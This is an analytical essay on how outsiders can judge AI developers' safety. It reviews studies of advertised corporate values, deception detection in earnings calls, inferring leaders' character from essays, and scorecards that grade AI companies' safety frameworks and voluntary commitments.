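*The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), by the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, recorded the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, advertised on their websites. Studying many companies avoided the problem of picking one after a scandal. About 85% had a section on values. Innovation was the most common value, and roughly 70% of the companies claimed integrity or respect. The economists found no significant relation between the values a company advertised and its performance.

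The economists then used surveys in which employees reported whether managers were honest and ethical and whether their actions matched their words. Companies whose employees gave favourable answers tended to be more productive and profitable. The economists had found no such link between performance and the integrity claims on companies' websites.

This is evidence against relying on advertised values, but the main outcome was business performance, which is a poor stand-in for safety. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because profitable companies may find it easier to treat staff honestly. The survey data came from the Great Place to Work Institute, which companies approach to get on a list of good employers, so the worst workplaces are probably missing.

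Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull made a more direct comparison in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (2020). They collected the official values of more than 500 large companies and used software to analyse what employees wrote about the same topics on Glassdoor, an employer-review website. For each of nine common values, such as integrity, respect and innovation, they tested whether companies that claimed the value got better reviews on it. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative.

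People who write reviews are not typical employees, and software can misclassify their reviews. A company may also list a value because it knows it falls short, so a weak correlation does not necessarily imply dishonesty. Safety was not one of the nine values, but official statements are probably not much more informative about safety than about respect, which staff can observe every day.

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement from their association, the Business Roundtable, that companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2024), Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories' companies with others in the same industries. The signatories' companies had violated environmental and labour laws more often, paid more in penalties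 and spent more on lobbying.

If that result holds, signing was weak evidence of worse conduct. One explanation, following Spence's logic, is that signing takes almost no money or effort, and companies with a poor record have the most to gain from a better reputation. But size could also explain the result, because the association's members run some of the country's largest companies, which have more sites for inspectors to visit and more staff to complain. Researchers can adjust for size only imperfectly, and they can count only the violations that somebody caught. The safest conclusion is that signing did not identify the better-behaved companies.

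### Detecting deception in earnings calls

Other research looks for signs of deception in how executives talk. Each quarter, executives of listed American companies present their results on a conference call and answer analysts' questions. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, collected 29,663 transcripts of these calls from September 2003 to May 2007. They extracted 17,150 cases of a chief executive speaking on a call and 16,032 of a chief financial officer speaking.

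The researchers labelled a case deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts for that quarter. They tried four definitions of "serious". Under the strictest, a correction counted only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had charged the company or its executives with fraud or material misstatement. The researchers measured 19 features of each executive's words, such as the number of pronouns, negations and expressions of anxiety. They fitted a statistical model to nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits of the data.

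The table shows the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Definition of a deceptive case | Share of chief executives' cases | Result for chief executives | Result for finance chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with a sign of seriousness, such as a late filing or a change of auditor | 13.6% | 56.6% | 58.1% |
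| Irregularity, or an error in revenue or core expenses | 9.5% | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| Irregularity, such as an investigation or a lawsuit | 7.9% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| SEC enforcement action for fraud or material misstatement | 1.6% | 63.0% | 66.8% |

Deceptive executives referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", and mentioned shareholder value less often. Deceptive chief executives also used more words expressing extreme enthusiasm, such as "fantastic", and fewer expressing anxiety.

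The model did better than chance, but it would be of little use for accusing anyone. If an investigator used the strictest definition of deception and flagged the highest-scoring 10% of chief executives' cases, they would catch 24.7% of the deceptive cases and wrongly flag 9.9% of the truthful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Because only 1.6% of all cases were deceptive, only 3.9% of the flagged cases would be, and the rest would be false alarms.

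Accuracy alone can make a model look better than this. Language Log's *Linguistic Deception Detection*, a largely admiring review of an earlier version of the study, explains that a rule labeling every executive truthful would have been right about 90% of the time, more often than the model. It also notes that the label applies to an entire call. The method therefore can't identify which statement was false.

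Larcker and Zakolyukina had no direct evidence that anyone lied. They assumed executives knew the accounts were wrong, but some may not have known. Unscripted answers and prepared remarks predicted serious corrections to the accounts about equally well, although the researchers had expected the answers to be more revealing. Investor-relations consultants told them executives sometimes rehearse extensively for likely questions. A podcast interview with an AI company's leader may therefore be no more revealing than an essay.

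### Signs of deception or signs of who is speaking

A model can also succeed by identifying the type of person or company speaking. The review *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* covers Larcker and Zakolyukina's study among many others.

According to that 2019 review, deception was linked to words of certainty among finance chiefs but to words of hesitation among chief executives, and one possible reason is that the model had picked up the executives' personal styles. Larcker and Zakolyukina divided their cases at random and don't report keeping each executive's calls in the same group. If one of an executive's calls was used to train the model and another to test it, the model could have scored well partly by recognising the speaker's style.

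In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) matched 109 calls that came before a company withdrew its published accounts with 218 calls from companies that had not done so. The matched calls were always from the same quarter and mostly from the same industry. No company appeared in both the training and the test data. For comparison, they also built a second model without the calls, using only public facts such as the company's size, losses, late reports and changes of auditor.

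On the same scale as in the table, the model based on the calls' wording reached 63% and the one based on public facts reached 65%. Adding the wording to the public facts produced no detectable improvement, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful one. Much of the wording model's success came from companies connected with special-purpose acquisition companies, shell firms that exist to take a private business public. Without those companies, the model was no longer clearly better than chance. Calls from two or three years earlier scored about as high as the last call before the correction, which suggests that the model was detecting a type of company rather than signs of approaching trouble.

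Efe and his co-authors also gave the transcripts to a large language model after removing the names of companies and people. It scored 67%, but it could also identify the company in 66% of the transcripts. When they gave it only the company's name and the date, it still scored 65%. A person or model judging Amodei's or Musk's sincerity from an essay would face much the same problem. Most readers already have an opinion of the author and would soon recognize him even if his name were removed.

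Recordings may contain more information than transcripts. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, studied 1,039 earnings calls, including 212 from companies that later filed a report late. A language model that judged evasiveness from the text scored 55% at identifying those companies, while the length of the call alone scored 71%. Analyzing the text and audio together raised the score to about 89%. However, a late filing doesn't show that executives lied, and a method trained on earnings calls might not work on a podcast or a congressional hearing.

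### How chief executives affect safety through other people

Chief executives, however sincere, rarely work with the equipment themselves. Safe Work Australia's speaker noted that Hayward admitted he had known nothing about the well or its growing difficulties. Hayward's speeches could not have revealed decisions he did not know about, though they may have influenced the people who made them.

Sean Tucker, Babatunde Ogunfowora and Dayle Ehr surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 front-line employees in 54 organisations for *Safety in the C-Suite* (2016), a study of chief executives' influence on workplace safety. Where senior managers said the chief executive made safety a priority within the top team, supervisors tended to report a better safety climate. Employees in those organisations reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees with more support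 reported fewer injuries. This pattern fits HR Reporter's description of chief executives' influence as "vital — but indirect".

An effect gets weaker as it passes through several groups of people. Suppose each group influences only the next one, and the correlation is 0.5 at each step, from the chief executive's priorities to the top team's, then to supervisors' support, and then to injuries. The correlation between the chief executive's priorities and injuries would be 0.5³, or about 0.13. The correlation between public speeches and injuries would be even weaker, because speeches reflect those priorities imperfectly.

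Even a small correlation can matter to thousands of workers, so chief executives still have reason to care about safety. But because the correlation is small, outsiders have reason to prefer evidence from closer to the work. Tucker and his colleagues asked senior managers how the chief executive behaved among them, not how he sounded in public. Their survey also can't prove causation, since a good safety record might lead everyone to describe their bosses more favorably.

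### Applying these findings to AI developers

The weak relationship between companies' advertised values and their conduct is the finding that transfers best to AI labs. Researchers found it with different data and in companies from many industries, and the explanation, that such statements are easy to make, applies equally to an AI company. Showing that Anthropic's or OpenAI's published values are an exception would take specific evidence.

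The methods transfer less well to AI, partly because there are so few companies. In a sample of 500 companies, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant by the usual test, but it would have to be about 0.58 among the twelve whose safety frameworks SaferAI assessed. A study of AI companies could easily miss a real relationship between language and safety, and a researcher who tried many features of language would probably find some that correlated with safety among twelve companies by chance.

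The shortage of recorded accidents is just as serious a problem. Under their strictest definition, Larcker and Zakolyukina had 274 deceptive cases among chief executives, each backed by a regulator's formal action. AI has no comparable list of failures that an authority has investigated and classified. A clean record is also weak evidence of carefulness when accidents are rare. If a careless company had a 5% chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one had a 1% chance, the careful company would be only about 1.2 times as likely to go five years without one.

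AI companies also change faster than the companies in these studies. Larcker and Zakolyukina warned against applying their results to other years, because new accounting rules had made the period they studied unusual. Over a similar length of time, an AI company can multiply its revenue, replace its safety staff and rewrite its framework. Going public may also change a company, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found that employees of publicly traded companies rated their managers' integrity lower than employees of private companies did. Their comparison doesn't show that going public lowers these ratings, but it is a reason not to assume that evidence about Anthropic as a private company will still hold once it is public.

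The main weakness of the BP study is that the speeches were read by people who already knew about the accident. Researchers could avoid this by collecting speeches from every frontier developer, having readers rate them now, publishing the ratings, and comparing them with later events. They would also need to check whether the ratings predicted anything that the companies' public records did not. The small number of companies would still limit what they could conclude.

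## Reading a leader's character from speeches, essays and public image

People often read essays signed by chief executives such as Dario Amodei or Sam Altman to judge whether these leaders are honest, cautious or vain, because they expect such traits to affect what the company does under pressure. They assume that public material reveals a leader's character and that character predicts the company's decisions. Psychologists and management researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

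### Essays on Castro's Cuba

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) reported three experiments on how people infer a speaker's beliefs from what he says. In the first, 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that the instructor had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The second experiment used much the same essays but presented them as opening statements for a college debate.

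| Experiment | How the writer got the position | Average estimate, pro-Castro essay | Average estimate, anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chose it | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First | Instructor assigned it | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Second | Chose it | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second | Team adviser assigned it | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Readers allowed for the assignment, which cut the gap roughly in half, but the gap should have disappeared if an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer's beliefs. The readers understood that the writers had little choice. In the second experiment, those who read an assigned pro-Castro essay rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants had to write an assigned essay themselves before reading one, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates.

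Psychologists call this tendency the fundamental attribution error. People explain others' actions by their beliefs or character and give too little weight to their situation. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* traces the name to Lee Ross in 1977, but overstates the original finding by reporting that readers made no allowance for the assignment.

The size of the error depends on how much an assigned essay reveals about its writer's views. The writers could choose their own arguments, and a student who hated Castro could have refused the task, so the essay reveals something, but probably very little. If every supporter of Castro accepted the assignment and one in ten opponents refused it, a supporter would be only about 1.1 times as likely as an opponent to write a pro-Castro essay.

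### Positions that come with the job

A chief executive's job limits what they can say, even when nobody assigns them a topic. The head of a company with a reputation for caution has to write about danger, and the head of a company courting software developers has to write about opportunity. A useful check is whether someone else in the same job would say the same things. If almost any head of Anthropic would warn about AI risk, Amodei's warnings are weak evidence of his character. But he helped found the company and choose its message, so he has had more say in that message than a hired successor would.

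A leader who departs from the expected message reveals more. In Jones and Harris's second experiment, some writers were told to take one side but wrote a balanced essay. Readers rated support for Castro at about 40 for writers who had softened an attack on him, and 33 for those who had softened a defence. It was reasonable to infer the writers' views from these departures, since someone who disobeys an instruction probably has a reason. Yet readers gave almost the same rating, 41, to writers who had obeyed an order to defend Castro, as if obedience were as revealing as disobedience.

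For an AI company, the equivalent of disobedience is a statement that hurts the company's interests, such as a chief executive telling customers that a profitable product is unsafe. Readers can learn more about a leader's character from such remarks than from well-written passages about responsibility.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

The third experiment came closest to ghostwriting. Its analysis included 121 participants, who heard a speaker receive a list of arguments taken from letters to a newspaper, then heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation. They estimated the speaker's own view on a scale of 15 to 105. For a speaker from the North, estimates for the two speeches differed by 52 points when he had chosen his side and still by 30 points when he had not. Jones and Harris expected the gap to vanish if the speaker was handed a finished text and had no freedom to change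 it, but they did not test this.

Readers of an executive's essay rarely know how much of it the executive wrote. Ted Sorensen drafted much of John F. Kennedy's inaugural address, so anyone who judges Kennedy's character from its prose is partly judging Sorensen's. Legal review can also make a leader seem more evasive than he is, for example if a lawyer changes "we don't know how to control this" to "important challenges remain". A leader who approves a text takes responsibility for it, so the text is better evidence of what he is willing to sign than of his temperament.

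Leaders also adjust what they say to their audience. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing to go public made it sound like an ordinary company, while Amodei's essays dwell on how dangerous AI could become. Someone who read only one of these would picture either a conventional executive or a worried scientist, depending on which they read. Both texts can be honest, because investors and policymakers need to know different things. The points a leader repeats to every audience, including those that would rather not hear them, are a better guide to character.

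Selective quotation can make the same text support opposite readings of a leader's character. In his 2010 speech to shareholders, BP's Tony Hayward promised that safety was "our number one priority" and also promised to pursue cost efficiency "vigorously". An admirer could have quoted only the first promise, and a critic only the second. One safeguard is to choose which speeches and essays to study before reading any of them, and then to report everything relevant in them.

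### Success, failure and prior opinion

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after he noticed that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others too. In business, a company's success often leads people to rate its leaders highly on other qualities. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 now looks principled and far-sighted to many people, partly because the company went on to earn billions. If the company had run out of money in 2024, the decision would probably look timid, even though Amodei's reasons for it would have been the same.

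A reader's own opinions may have a similar influence. In the second experiment, among seven people who read an assigned pro-Castro essay, the readers' own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to the writer. Jones and Harris suggested that people fall back on their own views when the text and the circumstances conflict. Seven readers are far too few to establish this, and the pattern disappeared among those who had first written an assigned essay.

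Something similar seems to happen with AI leaders. Amodei's admirers take his warnings as sincere, while his critics take them as marketing, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Both groups can explain whatever Anthropic does next. If it delays a model, the admirers conclude that he meant what he wrote, and the critics conclude that he wants publicity. If it launches the model, the admirers say that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, and the critics say that the warnings were never serious. If both interpretations make a delay equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither side has learned anything about Amodei from the delay.

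### Measuring narcissism from annual reports

Some management researchers have tried to replace general impressions with things they can count. Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for traces of narcissism in public records. For *It's all about me* (2007) they studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They measured:

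- how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, from one point for no photograph to four for a picture of the executive alone that filled more than half a page;
- how often the company's press releases named the chief executive;
- how often the chief executive said "I", "me" or "my" in interviews;
- how much the chief executive earned compared with the company's second-highest-paid executive.

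Companies whose chief executives scored high on this index changed strategy more boldly and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme and fluctuated more, but on average were no better or worse than other companies' results. If the index does measure character, character predicted how much risk a company took but not how well it performed on average. Boldness is also different from carelessness about safety, since a chief executive who enjoys attention might rush out a dangerous model or announce a dramatic pause.

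Chatterjee and Hambrick checked the index by asking five stock analysts to rate 39 of the executives for narcissism. The analysts' ratings agreed closely with the index, with a correlation of 0.82. This gives the index some support, but the analysts worked from a very short definition and may have formed their opinions from the same public image and bold acquisitions.

Later work has undermined parts of the index, including the assumption that narcissists say "I" a lot. *The story of "I" tracking* (Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues) reports that early studies with small samples supported this assumption. Larger studies put the correlation near zero. The largest, *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues), covered 4,811 people, two languages and five measures of narcissism. Frequent use of "I" is more closely associated with depression and negative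 emotions, so a listener may mistake distress for vanity.

The other items may not reflect the leader's own choices, since a communications department may choose the photograph and a board committee usually sets the pay. In two simulations, people played a chief executive and made choices about photographs, pay and press releases. Their scores on the resulting index correlated at only 0.26 with the standard narcissism questionnaire among 601 online volunteers, and at 0.15 among 97 managing directors and chief executives in Germany. After a year of good profits at the imaginary company, scores rose among the volunteers but fell among the German executives. The index therefore partly reflects the company's performance, so it is hard to tell whether the leader's personality caused the results or the results changed how the leader appeared.

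Honsová et al. combined 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives and found that the relation between narcissism and company performance depended heavily on how researchers had measured narcissism. The relation was weak or even negative when executives described themselves, small and positive when other people rated them, and inconsistent when researchers used indirect measures such as a narcissism index or the size of a signature. Prague University of Economics and Business' *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, which describes the same research, concludes that nobody can yet tell whether such leaders help or harm their companies, and that researchers still lack a measure of top managers' narcissism that is both reliable and easy to obtain.

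Some researchers still develop indirect measures. In *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles, partly because older methods rarely work for executives below the top two posts. Using data on 12,791 executives at 1,582 American companies, they found substantial support for their predictions that narcissistic chief executives hire other narcissists into the top management team (TMT) and that the team's members leave more often. They also note that earlier researchers had linked narcissism in chief executives to both managerial fraud and reduced corporate misconduct. Someone who decided that an AI leader was a narcissist could therefore find support for opposite predictions about how the company will behave.

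These researchers had hundreds or thousands of executives to compare, and years of company results. A journalist or investor judging Musk or Altman from a few interviews has much less evidence and no reason to expect a more reliable answer.

### From character to decisions

Even a perfect judgement of character would leave much of the inference unsupported, because the leader's sincerity is only the first of the five claims that connect an essay to a company's conduct. The other four run from the leader's control of the company to staff following its procedures. If each of the five were 80% likely, independently of the others, they would all hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Certainty about the leader's sincerity would raise that only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

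The claims are probably not fully independent. A leader who cares about safety can appoint executives who share that priority, and those executives can write better procedures and hire more careful testers. Junge and colleagues' results on hiring suggest that a chief executive's personality can spread in roughly this way. If so, the real probability for a sincere leader is higher than 41%. It would be lower if competition were strong enough to give the priority only, say, a 50% chance of surviving.

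The same character may also lead to different behavior as circumstances change. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, studied risk-taking as a product of both personality and situation. Their "capability cues" are signals a leader might reasonably take as evidence of his current ability. A successful product launch or admiring press coverage could be such a cue. A founder who was sincerely cautious when his company was small and unproven may take more risks after several years of success.

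### When a leader's character is informative

A leader's public statements are most informative about character when they have stayed consistent for many years and in very different circumstances. Someone who held a view as an unknown researcher and still holds it as the head of a rich company is less likely to have adopted it for convenience. Statements made before the speaker had anything to sell are especially useful because there is little reason to suspect they were marketing.

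Some AI leaders warned about the dangers of AI before they founded their labs. Amodei was a lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk was giving similar warnings by 2014. These statements make it harder to argue that any of the three invented the danger to sell a product.

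They are much less useful for telling the companies apart, since all three men gave early warnings and then went on to build the technology. A leader can also believe that AI is dangerous without being willing to give something up because of it. To judge that willingness, a reader needs a record of choices in which the leader lost money or influence by acting on the belief, preferably more than one such choice and in more than one job.

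Character also matters more when a leader can impose a decision. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic's founders will largely control the votes at their company. If a founder's control were certain, only three uncertain claims would remain after sincerity, and the illustrative probability would rise from 41% to 51%. When a parent company or a powerful board can overrule the chief executive, outsiders have more reason to study the people who hold that power.

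### Writing the prediction down first

Anyone who thinks they understand a leader can test that understanding by writing down a prediction of one of the leader's decisions in advance. The prediction needs a date, a probability and a clear description of what would count as failure. "Altman will act responsibly" is too vague to be proved wrong, but someone could assign a probability to the claim that, within twelve months, OpenAI will announce a launch date for its best model and then postpone the launch by at least 30 days because of a safety test, while a rival's comparable model is on sale.

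The decision also has to be one for which rival readings of the leader's character would lead to different predictions. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a poor test, because it also made commercial sense. A better test is a decision where the safe choice is plainly less profitable.

Suppose an admirer of Altman gives the postponement a 60% chance and a critic gives it 15%. If the postponement happens, an observer who began undecided between the two should think the admirer 80% likely to be right, because the event was four times as likely on the admirer's reading. If twelve months pass without a postponement, the observer should instead think the admirer about 32% likely to be right. Neither outcome would settle the matter, so the two would need to make several such predictions and ask the same questions about Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg.

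They should also include a forecaster who ignores the leaders' personalities and uses only public facts, such as each company's finances and how often it has postponed launches. In Efe and his co-authors' study of earnings calls, adding executives' words to facts of that kind did not detectably improve the accuracy of predictions. If the admirer and the critic can't beat this forecaster over a series of predictions, their knowledge of the leaders' characters is not helping them predict what the companies will do.

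## Scoring AI companies on their published safety documents

Two people who read the same essay by Dario Amodei can disagree about his character, and neither can easily show where the other went wrong. Scorecards make such disagreements easier to examine because the scorers ask the same questions about every company. Three scorecards cover most of the leading AI developers.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept promises to the American government. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies on a much wider range of evidence, including lawsuits and lobbying.

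| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorers read | Safety frameworks only | Documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 | Company documents, test results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 |
| Who scored | Four researchers | Two of the four authors, with all four settling disagreements | Seven outside experts, most of them academics |
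| What they scored | 65 weighted criteria | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in six areas |
| Final number | Weighted average, from 0 to 100% | Share of indicators met | Average of letter grades, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) |

### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

SaferAI's 65 criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They come from a 2025 paper that three of the study's researchers co-wrote, so the researchers measured companies against their own idea of good practice. Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon.

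A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary answer. Saying "we will" scores higher than saying "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked that companies had been treated consistently. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so companies and critics can dispute any score.

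Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Magic, an American start-up, scored 11%, Naver of South Korea 10% and Cohere of Canada 8%. The median was 18%.

These figures look worse than they are, because Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that describe an ideal. A company that combined the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion would still score only 54%. But a company could reach that score, three times the median, by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks, without changing how its staff work. The researchers suspect something similar may already happen among companies further from the frontier, which can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

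G42's third place needs particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The researchers disclose this in their footnotes, and nothing suggests that they deliberately favoured the company. But people who know what a scorer looks for can write a document that scores well. G42 received 90% both for setting up a management risk committee and for promising annual external audits. Without the governance area, where it did best, it would fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Excluding G42 leaves the median score at 18%.

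Anthropic's narrow lead also depends on its governance score. Across the other three areas, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%. Their order therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives to internal rules about who makes decisions and who checks them, compared with, for example, a precise account of which test results would trigger stronger safeguards.

The scores are also out of date for Anthropic. The researchers scored its May 2025 policy, which Anthropic substantially rewrote on 24 February 2026, so the 34% shouldn't be used to judge the current version. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company justified the rewrite mainly by arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

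### Tone from the top and the rest of the document

Within governance, SaferAI scored three aspects of risk culture: tone from the top, attention to risk in daily work, and whether staff can speak up. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each received 50% for tone from the top, while Google DeepMind and Meta each received 10%.

These marks are based mostly on general statements. Amazon acknowledged that some capabilities could create severe risks and said it aimed not to expose those capabilities. xAI warned that advanced models could help "bad actors" and noted that the public worries about losing control of AI. Meta wrote of "advancing the state of the art in AI" and releasing models responsibly, but did not describe particular risks in that context. Google DeepMind presented its framework as a complement to Google's existing practices.

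Among the six companies whose tone Stelling and colleagues discuss, those with a better tone do not tend to have more detailed safeguards in the same document. We would expect them to if tone were a good guide to how seriously a company plans for danger.

| Company | Tone from the top | Safeguards ("risk treatment") | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| G42 | 50% | 24% | 24% |
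| Amazon | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 5% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 27% | 20% |
| Meta | 10% | 20% | 21% |

The four companies that scored 50% for tone average about 23% for safeguards, and the two that scored 10% average about 24%. Six companies are too few to establish that tone and safeguards are unrelated, but a company's two scores can differ widely, as xAI's do. It scored 5% for safeguards, the lowest of all twelve companies. It scored zero on protecting its models from theft because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon scored 74% on the same subject after describing its security in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses.

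Some of the other promises about culture are more specific. NVIDIA scored 75% for attention to risk in daily work, the highest mark, after promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI partly for saying that it might survey employees about where AI is heading. Eight companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA's promise of drills is better evidence than a sentence about taking safety seriously, because an employee would know if the drills never took place, although outsiders would still need to hear it from that employee.

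Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on speaking up, and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored only 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but didn't promise to protect staff from retaliation. Such a promise matters to a worried engineer, but a company can also make it in an employment contract or a separate policy, and SaferAI's researchers did not read those documents.

Another weakness of Anthropic's mark for tone is that it rested partly on the company's description of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the policy's 2026 revision removed the company's promise to pause on its own.

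Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies that document little and overrate companies that don't keep their promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. Because the scores measure only whether a company describes a process, a bad process can earn as much as a good one. A company could gain marks for setting a danger threshold so high that no test result would ever reach it, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the skill to find problems.

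A company's score can also change when its practice does not. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review safety decisions. The next version referred instead to an "appropriate governance function", and the company lost marks. The lower mark is a fair judgement of the document, because the new wording gives outsiders less information and makes the company harder to hold to account, but the same councils may have kept meeting as before.

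### When a zero means silence

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their own models (attack them in search of weaknesses) and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

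Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score.

Two co-authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 76%. Choosing "yes" or "no" at random with equal odds would produce 50% agreement, so 76% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They discussed the other 117 with the rest of the co-authors until they settled on a score. Much of the difficulty came from the White House's wording, since a commitment to "protecting children" could mean many different things.

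OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67%, and Apple 13%. The average was 54% in the published version of the paper. xAI did not make the commitments, so the researchers did not score it.

A low score can mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them privately, because the researchers gave a zero on any indicator for which they could not find adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything.

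The clearest example is the protection of model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have weak security, but a company with good security also has reason not to describe it to potential thieves. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Suppose eight of the 16 companies had such a programme and only Anthropic described it. Fifteen companies would then score zero, including seven that had the programme. A zero should therefore lower a reader's estimate that a given company has one only from 50% to 47%.

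A zero counts more against a company when it could hardly have kept the promise in secret. The companies also committed to encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by offering rewards known as bug bounties. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. Because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it, their silence is fairly good evidence that no such programme covered their AI systems.

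Points can be as misleading as zeros. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something else that undermined them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

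The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, which accounts for a little of the gap. The members also include some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford to document what they do.

The indicator closest to safety culture measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. To earn the point, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a start-up that scored 37% overall, earned it, by building safety assessments into their pre-launch steps and authorising staff to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic both missed this point, so their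 high totals are little evidence of whether their safety staff can overrule a product team.

The totals also aren't evidence that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. A company that had been red-teaming its models for years would earn the same point as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

### The Future of Life Institute's panel

For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on each company and sent it to seven reviewers. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

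This lets experts use evidence that a checklist would miss. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a middling average reflects broad agreement or a dispute among the reviewers.

The Summer 2026 edition appeared in July and was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website in late August. On a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Several of the highest-scoring companies were marked down for weakening their promises to pause development, the main subject of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

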